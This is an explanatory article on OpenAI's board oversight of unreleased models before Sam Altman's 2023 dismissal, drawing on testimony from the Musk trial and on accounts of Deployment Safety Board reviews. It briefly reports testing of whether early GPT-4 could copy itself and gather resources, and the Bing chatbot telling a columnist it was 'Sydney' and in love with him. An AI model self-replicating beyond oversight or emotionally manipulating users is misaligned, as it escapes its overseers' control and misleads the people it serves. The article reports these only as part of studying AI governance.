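# What OpenAI's board knew about unreleased models before it dismissed Sam Altman in 2023

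## OpenAI's board and its models in 2022 and 2023

OpenAI is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, best known for ChatGPT, the chatbot it released to the public on 30 November 2022. On 17 November 2023 its board of directors dismissed Sam Altman, a co-founder and the chief executive. OpenAI (2023) announced that a board review had found him "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had hindered the directors' work. The announcement gave no examples. Nearly all of the staff then threatened to resign, and Altman returned as chief executive five days after his dismissal.

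Former directors have since given examples, several of which concern AI models. The best known is that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. The episode has become the main public case of a general difficulty, which is that much of what an AI company's directors have to judge is out of public view. An unreleased model is an AI model that exists inside a company but is not available to the public. Internal deployment is the use of a model for the company's own work, whether or not the company ever releases it. A company may leave an unreleased model idle or use it to write the company's own code, and in either case nobody can find out about the model by opening an account.

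A director can learn about an unreleased model from the chief executive, the company's safety reviewers or staff who come forward, or by using it. How useful each source was at OpenAI depended first on who the directors were and what resources they had.

### A nonprofit board over a profit-making company

A board of directors appoints and can remove the chief executive, approves the largest decisions and oversees the rest, but does not run the organisation day to day. In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors and can vote them out if the business does badly. A nonprofit has no shareholders. Ebrahim (2026), a scholar at Tufts University, describes its board as responsible for key decisions and for upholding the organisation's mission.

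OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, but by 2019 its leaders had decided that they needed billions of dollars for computing power, which donations would not supply. They therefore created a "capped-profit" company, OpenAI LP, which the nonprofit's board controlled (OpenAI, 2019). Investors and employees could earn a return up to a fixed limit, which for the first investors was 100 times what they had put in, and anything above the limit belonged to the nonprofit. All investors and employees signed an agreement that the company's obligation to the OpenAI Charter, its statement of mission, came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake as a result. The mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that is better than people at most work) benefits all of humanity. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at any one time, and only directors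 without one could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict.

On paper the control was complete. Not For Private Gain, a campaign group that fought OpenAI's later plans to restructure, described the nonprofit as having full management control over the company. (The arrangement has since changed: Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, announced a recapitalisation after which the nonprofit holds shares in the company and, by his account, still controls it.)

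A director who looks after investors can rely largely on the accounts, but one who must decide whether a model will benefit humanity also needs to know what the model can do. The director needs to know this before the release, because there is much less to decide afterwards. OpenAI claimed that its board was in a position to make such decisions. In its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2022, the nonprofit told the US tax authority that it "governs and oversees all activities through its board", and it listed ChatGPT among the year's milestones.

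The same filing gives an idea of the nonprofit's resources. It had two employees in both 2022 and 2023, and one of them, the secretary and treasurer, spent three quarters of his working week on related organisations. The company had about 770 staff by the time of the dismissal. The nonprofit held net assets of $18.6 million at the end of 2022 and could presumably have hired advisers, but it had no technical team of its own to examine a model and report to the directors. Any information they got from inside the company came from people who ultimately worked for Altman.

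### The directors

Inside directors work for the company as well as sitting on its board, while outside directors do not work there and depend on others for information about it. OpenAI made this distinction in 2019, when it published a list of its board members divided into employees and non-employees.

At the end of 2022 the nonprofit reported nine voting directors, six of them independent. Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, compiled from archived web pages and tax filings the day after the dismissal, shows no sign of board changes during 2022, so the same nine people were probably on the board when ChatGPT came out.

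| Director | Position | Kind | November 2022 | Morning of 17 November 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | Inside | Member | Member |
| Greg Brockman | OpenAI executive; chairman of the board | Inside | Member | Member |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist of OpenAI | Inside | Member | Member |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer site | Outside | Member | Member |
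| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | Outside | Member | Member |
| Helen Toner | Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown University | Outside | Member | Member |
| Reid Hoffman | Co-founder of LinkedIn; investor | Outside | Member | Left in January 2023 |
| Shivon Zilis | Venture capitalist | Outside | Member | Left on 23 March 2023 |
| Will Hurd | Former Republican congressman | Outside | Member | Left on 13 July 2023 |

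The "outside" directors were not all free of ties. Zilis and Hurd each received $75,000 from a related organisation in 2022. OpenAI must still have counted both as independent, since it counted six of its nine directors as independent and the other three were executives. ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, which collects the nonprofit's filings, lists payments to Zilis of $200,000 in 2020 and $100,000 in 2021. Loeber objected more strongly to D'Angelo, who was building Poe, a chat platform that ran partly on OpenAI's models and partly competed with them. He also thought it inappropriate that Toner and McCauley both sat on the advisory board of the same AI governance organisation. None of this shows that anybody acted improperly, as Loeber acknowledged.

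The outside directors also worked part-time. OpenAI's 2022 return lists each of them at three hours a week for the nonprofit, plus three for related organisations for McCauley. It lists the inside directors at five hours for the nonprofit and 35 for related organisations. OpenAI's *Form 990* for 2023 gives three hours for every outside director, including those who left early in the year, so the figures are clearly round estimates rather than records of hours worked. Taken at face value, they give the three outside directors of autumn 2023 a combined nine hours a week.

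Hoffman explained his departure by possible conflicts with his investments, and Hurd by his campaign for president. Loeber could not establish why Zilis left. The board filled none of the three seats. OpenAI's bylaws allowed a majority of directors to remove any director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. When the board had nine members, a majority was five, and the six outside directors could have reached it on their own. With six members, a majority was four, and only three of the directors were outsiders. They therefore needed the vote of someone who worked at the company, which Sutskever provided on 17 November.

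Loeber thought that the firing would have been less likely if even one of the three departed directors had stayed. That may be true, because another person in the discussion can change its outcome, but it does not follow from the vote count. Four votes are also a majority of seven, so the board would have needed two more members before the same four people fell short. The departures clearly ended the outside directors' majority. After July 2023, the outside directors needed an inside director's vote to act, and they got it from the chief scientist, who knew the models at first hand.

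### What existed and what the public had

The next table sets the main models beside the size of the board at each date.

| Date | Event | State of the model | Directors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2022 | Outside testers start work on an early GPT-4 | Exists inside OpenAI; unreleased | 9 |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT | Public from this day; the model series under it finished training in early 2022 | 9 |
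| March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | Public, about seven months after outside testers first had it | 8, then 7 after Zilis left |
| November 2023 | OpenAI announces GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of GPT-4 | Existed before the announcement; developers get a preview this month | 6 |
| 17 November 2023 | The board dismisses Altman and removes Brockman as chairman | GPT-4 public, GPT-4 Turbo in preview | 6, then 4 |
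| 22 November 2023 | Altman returns as chief executive | No change | 3 agreed in principle |

Accounts differ on the last date. According to TechCentral's *This is the new OpenAI board* (2023), OpenAI announced the agreement on Tuesday, 21 November. It was late evening in California and already 22 November further east.

When ChatGPT launched in November 2022, OpenAI had already had a stronger model, GPT-4, for at least three months. A director who followed the company only through the news would have thought ChatGPT was OpenAI's best model until GPT-4 was released in March 2023. GPT-4 is therefore the clearest case in these two years of an unreleased model that directors needed to be told about.

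ChatGPT is a slightly different case. Its language model came from a series that developers could already use, and the launch added a free chat page that anyone could open. A director who did not know about the launch was unaware of a release decision but might still have known what the technology could do. Much of the press coverage of the dismissal did not distinguish between not knowing about the release and not knowing about the technology.

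OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo on 6 November 2023, eleven days before the board dismissed Altman. The model clearly existed before the announcement, but the date alone doesn't show how long the company had been using it internally.

### The accounts and what they are worth

The dates are mostly well established, but what the directors knew on those dates is less certain, because almost all of the evidence comes from people who had a side in the dispute.

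Most of what the public learned in November 2023 about the board's knowledge of unreleased models came from news reports that cited anonymous sources. Reuters, for example, relied on such sources when it reported that staff had written to the board about a research project reportedly called Q*. Anonymous sources may be well placed and truthful, and a careful reporter will have checked what they say, but readers cannot. In the days around the dismissal, many people at OpenAI and among its investors also had strong reasons to promote one version of events or another.

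In May 2024 Toner gave a long podcast interview under her own name. It was an improvement on earlier accounts because it was firsthand, specific and could be disproved. But she spoke six months after the events, to a friendly audience, with nobody there to present the other side. She had also lost her board seat when Altman returned, which gave her a strong reason to defend the decision to dismiss him.

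The new board formed a special committee, which hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023 to review Altman's dismissal. WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents and, according to the summary OpenAI published, conducted dozens of interviews. No other inquiry is known to have had as much access to both sides. However, WilmerHale was working for the board that had replaced the one under review, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings without the underlying documents.

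In 2025, witnesses gave depositions, answering questions from both parties' lawyers under oath before the trial. These accounts deserve more weight than interviews because a witness who lies risks prosecution for perjury. They still have gaps, since witnesses answer only what the lawyers ask and the lawyers choose which passages to show the court. The trial in April and May 2026 added public cross-examination. Even sworn testimony is better evidence of what the witness heard than of what Altman knew or meant. Two former directors who agree are also not fully independent witnesses, because they decided together to dismiss him.

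Documents from the time would be better evidence than any of these. OpenAI reported in its filing for 2023 that it documented its governing body's meetings as they took place, so minutes should exist. They could settle whether a subject came up at a meeting, but would be much less useful for showing that nobody had mentioned it in a call or an email.

All of the sworn testimony comes from one lawsuit. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued Altman, Brockman and the company in 2024 for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Microsoft was also a defendant. Musk claimed that they had turned a charity into a business for their own benefit. He sought Altman's removal from the board and $150 billion for charity. According to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), the federal trial in Oakland, California, lasted three weeks, and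 Toner and McCauley testified about the decision to fire Altman.

On 18 May 2026, nine jurors found after two hours that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims the same day. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the limit was three years and that the jury did not rule on the merits. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because when time ran out is a question of fact and the jury had substantial evidence for its answer.

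No court has decided whether the former directors' accounts are true. OpenAI's win does not count against those accounts, and Toner's and McCauley's testimony under oath does not amount to a finding in their favour. A ruling on the merits probably would not have settled the point either. The claims depended on whether Altman's and Brockman's dealings with Musk when they set up OpenAI had created a charitable trust, and whether the later restructuring broke it. A jury could have answered both questions without deciding what Altman told his board about ChatGPT or GPT-4.

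## What the chief executive told the board

Directors of most companies learn about the business from the people who run it. Executives write the papers for board meetings, and the chief executive usually settles the agenda with the chair. Between meetings, the chief executive emails or phones the directors when something seems important. Directors can ask for more, but only about things they have heard of. What they know about an unreleased model therefore depends a lot on what the chief executive thinks is worth mentioning.

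OpenAI's outside directors relied on Sam Altman for information more than most outside directors rely on a chief executive. The chair could have pressed him on their behalf, but the chair, Greg Brockman, was also an OpenAI executive. Helen Toner, one of the outside directors, later called Altman the board's "main conduit to the company".

On 1 October 2022, Altman emailed the board about OpenAI's open-source strategy, which he said the company had been discussing and would return to at the next board meeting. In the meantime, he wanted to build and release a language model that people could run on their own computers and that was about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. He wanted to do this before Stability, a rival company, or anyone else did. He thought the release would discourage others from publishing similarly powerful models and make it harder for new efforts to raise money.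 The email became an exhibit in the Musk trial, and Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, published an excerpt.

By two months before ChatGPT came out, Altman had emailed the directors about a model that did not yet exist and the reasons for building it. OpenAI did not release that model in 2022 or 2023. One email is not enough to establish how often Altman wrote to the board like this, but it is evidence against the idea that he told the directors nothing about his plans for models.

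### The directors' accounts of ChatGPT

In May 2024, Toner said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* that Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied outright, according to the transcript in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*. Her first example was that the board had no advance notice of ChatGPT. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," she said. She also said that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, that he had given it inaccurate information about safety processes, and that he had lied to other directors to get her removed. Toner joined the board in late 2021, according to Local News Matters (2026), so she had first-hand knowledge of about two of those years.

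She repeated the ChatGPT claim under oath, in a video deposition that the jury watched on 6 May 2026. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, reported that she had learned of ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. She was not surprised, because "I was used to the board not being very informed about things." She said this had led her to believe that Altman was not motivated to help the board with its oversight.

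Reports of Toner's deposition differ on which release she said the board learned about on social media. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) names ChatGPT, as did The Verge's reporters, but Local News Matters names "ChatGPT-4". If Toner had meant GPT-4, the charge would be much more serious, because the outside directors would have missed the release of the company's strongest model. Two of the three reports, and her own words in 2024, point to ChatGPT. Local News Matters probably combined two parts of her testimony, since the same sentence also mentions Microsoft's early use of GPT-4.

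Tasha McCauley, another of the directors who dismissed Altman, also testified. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* summarizes her testimony that Altman failed to inform the board about the decision to launch ChatGPT publicly. As a result, she said, the board's main way of overseeing the company was "being called into question", and the directors "did not have a high degree of confidence at all" that the information they were getting allowed them to make informed decisions.

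Shivon Zilis is in some ways the most useful witness, because she left the board in March 2023 and had no part in the dismissal. She considered Altman a friend and sent him a message of support after the board fired him. According to Lopatto, Peters and Field (2026), she testified that nobody had discussed ChatGPT's broad release with the nonprofit's board, and that this had come up in a board meeting. She said the "entire board had voiced extreme concern" about the launch happening "without any semblance of board communication". This was the first concern about Altman that she had raised internally.

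She also had strong ties to the other side of the lawsuit. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* reports that she works for Neuralink, one of Musk's companies, and is the mother of four of his children. Musk's lawyers represented her, and OpenAI's lawyer played clips of her deposition to show that some of her answers had changed. Her description of the launch as "that whole massive thing" must also partly reflect hindsight, because ChatGPT became massive only after people started using it.

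Toner, McCauley and Zilis, half of the six outside directors in November 2022, have all said under oath that the board had no advance notice of the launch. Altman's explanation of it doesn't contradict them, so it is reasonable to treat the lack of notice as a fact and to argue only about what it means.

### The Startup Fund

Toner complained that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture capital fund that invests in young AI companies, while he kept presenting himself as an independent director with no financial stake in OpenAI. Directors with such a stake could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

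OpenAI explained the arrangement in February 2024, before Toner's interview. The blog post *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show* quotes the explanation. OpenAI said that it had wanted to start the fund quickly, that putting it in Altman's name was the easiest way to do so under the company's structure, and that it had always meant this to be temporary. It also said that Altman had no personal investment or financial interest in the fund. By April 2024 he no longer owned it.

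Altman gave a different reason in court. Lopatto and Field (2026) reported his testimony that he never received any money from the fund and "temporarily held the gp position" (the general partner, or GP, controls a fund). He said that he was the only executive without OpenAI equity, and that making anyone else the general partner would have had adverse tax consequences. Both reasons may be true, but they only explain why the fund was in his name, not why the outside directors did not hear about it.

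Altman also testified that he had fully disclosed his conflicts of interest and recused himself where appropriate, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). His testimony may be compatible with Toner's account, although the two appear to conflict. Musk's lawyer had been asking about OpenAI's dealings with companies in which Altman had invested, and if Altman believed he had no financial interest in the fund, he may not have considered it a conflict to disclose.

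Zilis's testimony about Helion, a nuclear fusion company, makes this reading more plausible. Altman and Brockman were both investors in Helion when OpenAI was considering a large energy deal with it. Zilis thought the deal was "super out of left field", but she testified that the board knew about both men's interests and that neither of them voted. So the outside directors did hear about at least one obviously financial conflict. McCauley, however, testified that directors worried about Altman's disclosure of potential conflicts in general.

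The other half of Toner's claim is harder to check. The blogger looked for a public statement in which Altman denied having any financial interest in OpenAI and found none. The closest was his remark to a Senate hearing in 2023 that he had no equity in the company. This was literally true, but Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, attacked it at the trial because Altman had held an indirect interest through another company. Toner may have been thinking of private conversations with the board, in which case the public has only her account of what he said.

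Although the fund had nothing to do with what any model could do, it bears on how far the outside directors could rely on Altman, their main source. A director who finds out late about a chief executive's business arrangements will reasonably wonder what else they haven't been told.

### The replies

Bret Taylor, who became chairman of the board after Altman's return, answered Toner in a statement read out at the end of the podcast episode. Taylor said he was disappointed that she "continues to revisit these issues". He said that an independent committee of the board and the law firm WilmerHale had extensively reviewed the events of November. They had concluded that the previous board was not acting on worries about whether OpenAI's products were safe and secure or how fast development was moving. Nor, he said, had the company's finances or what it told investors, customers and business partners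 been the reason. He added that more than 95 per cent of employees, including senior leaders, had asked for Altman's reinstatement and the board's resignation.

None of this addresses Toner's examples, and her account and Taylor's statement could both be entirely true. Taylor's list covers statements to investors, customers and business partners, but Toner was complaining about statements to directors. Most of the employees who wanted Altman back could not have known what he had told the board in private.

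Altman responded to the ChatGPT example in an interview on 29 May 2024, the day after the podcast came out, saying that he "respectfully, but very significantly" disagreed with Toner's recollection. He said that ChatGPT had been a low-key research release and that the company "did not expect what happened to happen". OpenAI had already had GPT-3.5, the underlying model, available for about eight months. It had also "long since finished training GPT-4" and was working out how to release it gradually. He said that the company had "talked a lot with our board about a release plan".

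The claim of modest expectations is credible. *The Atlantic* reported that many employees who weren't directly involved, some of them in safety roles, didn't realise the launch had happened. According to one employee, some of those who did know had started a betting pool on the number of users in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000.

The "release plan" is harder to interpret because Altman did not say what it was for. If it was for ChatGPT, he was contradicting Toner, McCauley and Zilis. But he began discussing the gradual release of GPT-4 almost immediately afterwards, so he may have meant that. In that case, the outside directors had heard about GPT-4, which was still secret, but not about the weaker ChatGPT, which was about to be released. Board papers from the autumn of 2022 would show which he meant.

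Altman testified on 12 May 2026, and his reported answers were less specific than his reply two years earlier. When Molo asked whether he was completely trustworthy, Altman said he thought so. *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (Ruwitch, 2026) reports that he also conceded he had surely been untruthful at some points in his life. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) takes its title from a line it quotes.

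Molo then named four witnesses who had testified that Altman lied to or misled them: Toner, McCauley, Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Altman said he wasn't aware of what they had said but did not agree. Gold and Delouya (2026) reported in *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI* that Altman mostly asked Molo to point him to specific testimony or said he did not know of the accusations. He would not concede that the board had fired him for lying, and attributed the dismissal to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. "I feel badly for the misunderstandings" with the board, he said.

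Altman denied being dishonest there, but he hardly explained what he had told the directors and when. This was partly because Molo spent more than ten minutes of the questioning on people who had called Altman a liar, until the judge wanted him to move on. Altman's May 2024 reply still appears to be his fullest explanation of the ChatGPT launch.

### A product decision, and six directors who missed it

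Developers had been able to use GPT-3.5 since March 2022, although people often tell the ChatGPT story as if OpenAI had hidden a breakthrough from its board. After Toner's interview, Andrew Mayne, who had worked at OpenAI, said he didn't understand why the board's lack of notice was such a big deal, since ChatGPT was a safer version of a model that was already public. He was mostly right, but the version tuned for conversation was new. Toner rejected speculation that a technical advance had frightened the directors (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*).

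The board was responsible for OpenAI's mission, so it still had good reason to want to hear about the launch in advance. Altman's October 2022 email was based on the idea that releasing even a fairly weak model affects what competitors build and whether they can raise money. By that reasoning, a release is a strategic decision whatever the model's capability. But Altman could not have warned the directors about a success that nobody at the company expected.

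*An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show* sensibly proposes asking whether Altman broke a clear expectation that the board had set. No such rule from before the launch has become public. Without one, the fact that Altman did not notify the board is weak evidence that he was dishonest, but much better evidence that the board's way of learning about launches was unreliable. Whether a chief executive hides a launch or sincerely thinks it too minor to mention, the outside directors are equally uninformed and cannot tell which happened.

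It also isn't quite accurate that "the board" learned of ChatGPT from Twitter, because three of the nine directors worked at OpenAI. Altman knew about the launch, and Brockman and Sutskever almost certainly did. Those left out were outside directors, and any of the three insiders could have emailed them. All three may have decided to keep quiet, but it seems more likely that nobody thought to tell them, or that Brockman and Sutskever assumed it was Altman's job. A year later Sutskever did go to the outside directors on his own, and in the excerpt from his testimony in *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he confirms that he sent them his 52-page memo.

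Zilis's evidence matters most for judging what happened afterwards. If the directors did voice "extreme concern" at a board meeting, Altman knew from then on that they expected to be told about launches in advance. Zilis left the board in March 2023, so the meeting probably took place within four months of ChatGPT's release, and the minutes should give the date. After that meeting, "we thought it was minor" is a much weaker excuse for not telling the board. The former directors' later complaints are about GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, where the missing information concerned safety reviews.

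## What the board was told about safety reviews

OpenAI and Microsoft, which had invested in OpenAI and supplied its computing power, jointly ran the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), a panel that reviewed whether strong new models were safe to release. The DSB was separate from OpenAI's board of directors. In news reports, "joint safety board" and "safety committee" refer to the DSB. The former directors' complaints about GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo concern what the DSB had approved and what the directors were told about it.

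### How the Deployment Safety Board worked

Most public information about the DSB comes from two documents that the companies wrote for the British government before its AI Safety Summit in November 2023. OpenAI published its document on 26 October, three weeks before the board dismissed Altman. Companies usually present their own safety work to governments in the best light, so the documents are better evidence of how the review was supposed to run than of how it ran.

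Microsoft wrote that the two companies had set up the DSB's processes in 2021. Together they defined capability thresholds above which a model needed a review before its first release or a "downstream deployment", such as its use in another product. Staff then documented how they had identified, measured and managed the model's risks, including, where appropriate, through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) and evaluations by outsiders.

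The DSB then decided whether the deployment could go ahead. *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk* (OpenAI, 2023) states that the DSB approved deployment decisions "by either party". Microsoft therefore needed the DSB's approval to put a model above the threshold into its search engine, Bing, just as OpenAI did to offer the model to its own customers. Microsoft also ran its own later safety review of the model as part of a finished product.

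The DSB had no say over earlier steps, such as whether to train a model of a certain size. The wording about a "first release" suggests that internal deployment did not require a review either. If so, OpenAI could use a finished model internally for months without DSB review, and a director who read every DSB file would have learned about the model from those files only when someone proposed launching it.

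OpenAI described GPT-4 as the first deployment eligible for DSB review. ChatGPT ran on a weaker model, so its launch, which the outside directors missed, probably fell below the threshold and would not have produced a DSB file.

Neither company's description of the DSB states who its members were, how many there were, or what happened if the two companies disagreed. Neither mentions the DSB reporting to OpenAI's directors, who presumably heard about its decisions from executives, if at all. A month after the dismissal, OpenAI announced that a new advisory group would send its safety reports to the company's leaders and the directors at the same time, according to ETV Bharat. This suggests that the directors had not already been getting such reports.

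A statement that the DSB has approved a model leaves out nearly everything the testers learned. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, outside specialists compared it with search engines on questions about nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons. They found that GPT-4 alone was not enough for someone to acquire such a weapon, but that it shortened the research, in some cases by several hours. Cybersecurity experts found that it could explain weaknesses in short pieces of source code but was poor at building attacks on them. The Alignment Research Center tested whether early versions could copy themselves and gather resources without human help, and found them ineffective at this.

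OpenAI's document doesn't state that these results went into the DSB's file, but they are the kind of evidence that Microsoft described. Directors who read them could have judged whether saving several hours on weapons research was unacceptable or trivial, but they could not have judged that from the word "approved" alone.

### Three enhancements to GPT-4

The earliest disputed statement concerns GPT-4, the DSB's first case. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, published by the online education company DeepLearning.AI, summarises an excerpt from a book by *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey. According to this summary, Altman told the board in winter 2022 that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one.

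"Winter 2022" almost certainly means the winter of 2022–23, because outside testers first got access to GPT-4 in August 2022 and OpenAI released it in March 2023. Altman therefore made the statement within a few months of the ChatGPT launch, which had already annoyed the outside directors.

The summary doesn't name the three enhancements, and it is still unclear what they were. GPT-4 was not yet public, so an "enhancement" could be a new ability or a new way of offering the model to customers. These carry different risks, so it is hard to judge how much the error mattered without knowing which enhancement the DSB had approved. The error would have mattered most if the directors were about to rely on all three approvals in a decision, and least if Altman mentioned them in passing and OpenAI had no immediate plans to launch the other two.

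Hagey's account relies on insiders, and readers cannot tell which of them supplied this story. Toner is an obvious candidate, since she discovered the discrepancy. In 2024 she made the general complaint that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about safety processes. That fits the story, but it would not be independent confirmation if she was also Hagey's source. The claim is unusually easy to check, because both OpenAI and Microsoft should have the file showing whether the DSB approved the other two enhancements before Altman spoke.

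Altman does not appear to have answered this claim specifically. OpenAI gave Toner a general reply, that the outside review had not traced the dismissal to safety concerns, but this is about the directors' reasons for dismissing him. Altman could have misstated two approvals even if the directors dismissed him for something else, and they could have objected to the misstatement without thinking GPT-4 dangerous. Toner and McCauley both contributed to the review, so the lawyers could have asked them about the approvals, but OpenAI has not published the documents that would show what the lawyers found.

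Altman may have made an honest mistake. The process was new, and people may have disagreed about what counted as approval, or he may have repeated what somebody else told him. But there were only three items to keep track of, and the DSB had not reviewed any earlier model. Altman could have checked with the DSB before telling his directors that it had approved something controversial.

### Microsoft's test in India

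In February 2023, Microsoft announced a version of Bing with a chatbot and opened it to a limited set of users. The chatbot soon became notorious. In a long exchange with *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose, it wrote that its real name was Sydney and that it was in love with him. Fortune (2023) then reported that users in India appeared to have encountered the chatbot months earlier. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* dated the test there to November 2022 and cited user complaints from that time. According to Semafor, Microsoft did not initially reveal the test.

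None of this early coverage was about the DSB, and the claim that Microsoft had skipped a review came later. Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception* relays a report by *The Wall Street Journal* that Microsoft had tested the unreleased GPT-4 in India without the DSB's approval. One of OpenAI's outside directors learned of the test from an employee after a board meeting that Altman had attended without mentioning it. The directors received no official notice.

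A director could have read in February 2023 that Microsoft had tested a strange chatbot in India. To learn that the test broke the company's own safety procedure, the director would also have needed to know which model the chatbot used, that the model was above the threshold, and that the DSB had not approved it. A newspaper reader would not have known these facts, though OpenAI employees might have.

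Rosie Campbell, who worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024 and was on its "AGI readiness" team, testified about the test on 7 May 2026. According to NeuronFeed, a news site, she said that Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in India through Bing before the DSB had evaluated it. Her testimony matters because complaints from Indian users show that a chatbot existed but not which model it ran on. Musk's lawyers called her as a witness, and she had left OpenAI after it dissolved her team, so she was not neutral. But she was not one of the directors who dismissed Altman, and she thought the India model itself posed little risk.

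Campbell's view is a serious point in the companies' favour. The worst known result of the Bing launch was a set of disturbing conversations, and Microsoft responded by limiting their length. But that doesn't show that skipping the review was harmless. Microsoft's own document includes "model capability discovery" in the scope of a DSB review, so one purpose of the review was to find out what a model could do before the public used it. Microsoft may have had good evidence from its own testing, but the companies had agreed to make the decision together.

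Microsoft was primarily responsible for the missing approval. Its October 2023 document describes step by step how the company launched the Bing chatbot, with extensive red teaming before a "limited release preview" and a gradual release that let it deal with problems as they arose. The document's description of the launch does not mention the Indian test.

The charge that Altman knowingly kept the test and its missing approval from the directors depends on what he knew by the time of the board meeting. An employee knew enough to tell a director, so Altman probably knew too, but this is not proof, and the date of the meeting is not public. He might also have known about the test but not that it lacked approval. He does not appear to have given his own account, and OpenAI's general reply about the reasons for the dismissal does not clarify what he knew.

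Dixit (2023), in *OpenAI warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*, relayed another *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had cautioned Microsoft against deploying a chatbot based on an unreleased GPT-4 too early. If that is right, OpenAI has a partial defence, because it did not let the Bing launch go ahead without raising concerns. It would also mean that people at OpenAI had discussed Bing's risks with Microsoft while at least one outside director was relying on an employee for news of the Indian test.

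### The legal clearance for GPT-4 Turbo

By autumn 2023, OpenAI was preparing to announce GPT-4 Turbo. Windows Central describes a screenshot, purportedly from Mira Murati's Slack channel, in which Altman indicated that OpenAI's legal team had said GPT-4 Turbo did not need a DSB review. The company's lead counsel contradicted this.

The jury in the Musk trial watched Murati's video deposition on 6 May 2026. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Under Threat of Perjury* that she testified Altman had told her the lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the DSB. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no". Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026) quotes her saying she had checked with Jason Kwon, the general counsel, and that "what Jason was saying and what Sam was saying were not the same thing". According to AI Directory, she made sure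 the model went through the DSB anyway.

Murati's testimony and the screenshot are stronger evidence than exists for the three approvals. She was under oath and describing conversations she had taken part in, and the screenshot, if genuine, dates from the time. She testified that Altman had sometimes deceived her and others, but Khaleej Times reports that she had wanted him to remain chief executive. She now runs her own AI company, Thinking Machines Lab, so she stands to gain somewhat from OpenAI's difficulties.

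Murati inferred that Altman had not been truthful because what he told her differed from what Kwon told her, but Altman could have misunderstood Kwon or spoken to another lawyer. The DSB had already reviewed GPT-4, and somebody could reasonably have argued that a newer version did not need a full review of its own. By Murati's account, however, Altman told her that the legal team had decided this, rather than presenting it as his own view. That made his position harder for her to overrule, although she could check it with the legal team.

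Altman made a general denial at the trial but did not give a different account of what Kwon had advised. OpenAI's statement about the outside review does not include one either.

Reports also conflict on whether the DSB reviewed the model. According to the local news site Piedmont Exedra, Musk's lawyer, Molo, questioned David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified as an expert on nonprofits. Molo contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Murati's reported testimony supports the claim that Altman made a false statement but contradicts the claim that there was no review, unless the DSB reviewed the model only after its release. Her version is more likely to be right because she says she sent the model to the DSB.

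Schizer's job was to give an opinion on the facts as Molo put them, not to say whether they were true. He said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, because safety was a core part of OpenAI's mission. Musk's side paid him $1,500 an hour, and he estimated his earnings from the case at $300,000 to $375,000. When one of Microsoft's lawyers stressed during cross-examination that Schizer knew nothing about AI technology, Schizer replied that he didn't need to in order to judge a nonprofit board's responsibilities.

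His argument is good, and most of it still holds if the review did take place. A board can tolerate a wrong prediction about a model much more easily than false information about whether the company has followed its procedure, because directors rely on the procedure when they cannot judge the model themselves. The weaker part is the assumption that Altman knowingly said something false, which Schizer had to take from Molo.

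Altman told Murati, not the directors, that the lawyers had cleared GPT-4 Turbo. The outside directors learned of this later from a memo that Sutskever compiled and sent them. Murati had supplied many of the memo's screenshots, including this exchange. If she had believed Altman, she might have repeated his claim to the directors in good faith. They would then have heard it from both the chief executive and the chief technology officer, and the agreement would have looked like confirmation.

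### What it took to find an error

The directors received statements about safety reviews rather than the reviews themselves, and a false statement came to light only when somebody compared it with what had happened. Toner found that the DSB's approvals did not match what Altman had told the board. Murati checked a statement by asking Kwon. The directors had no statement about India to check, and an employee had to bring up the subject.

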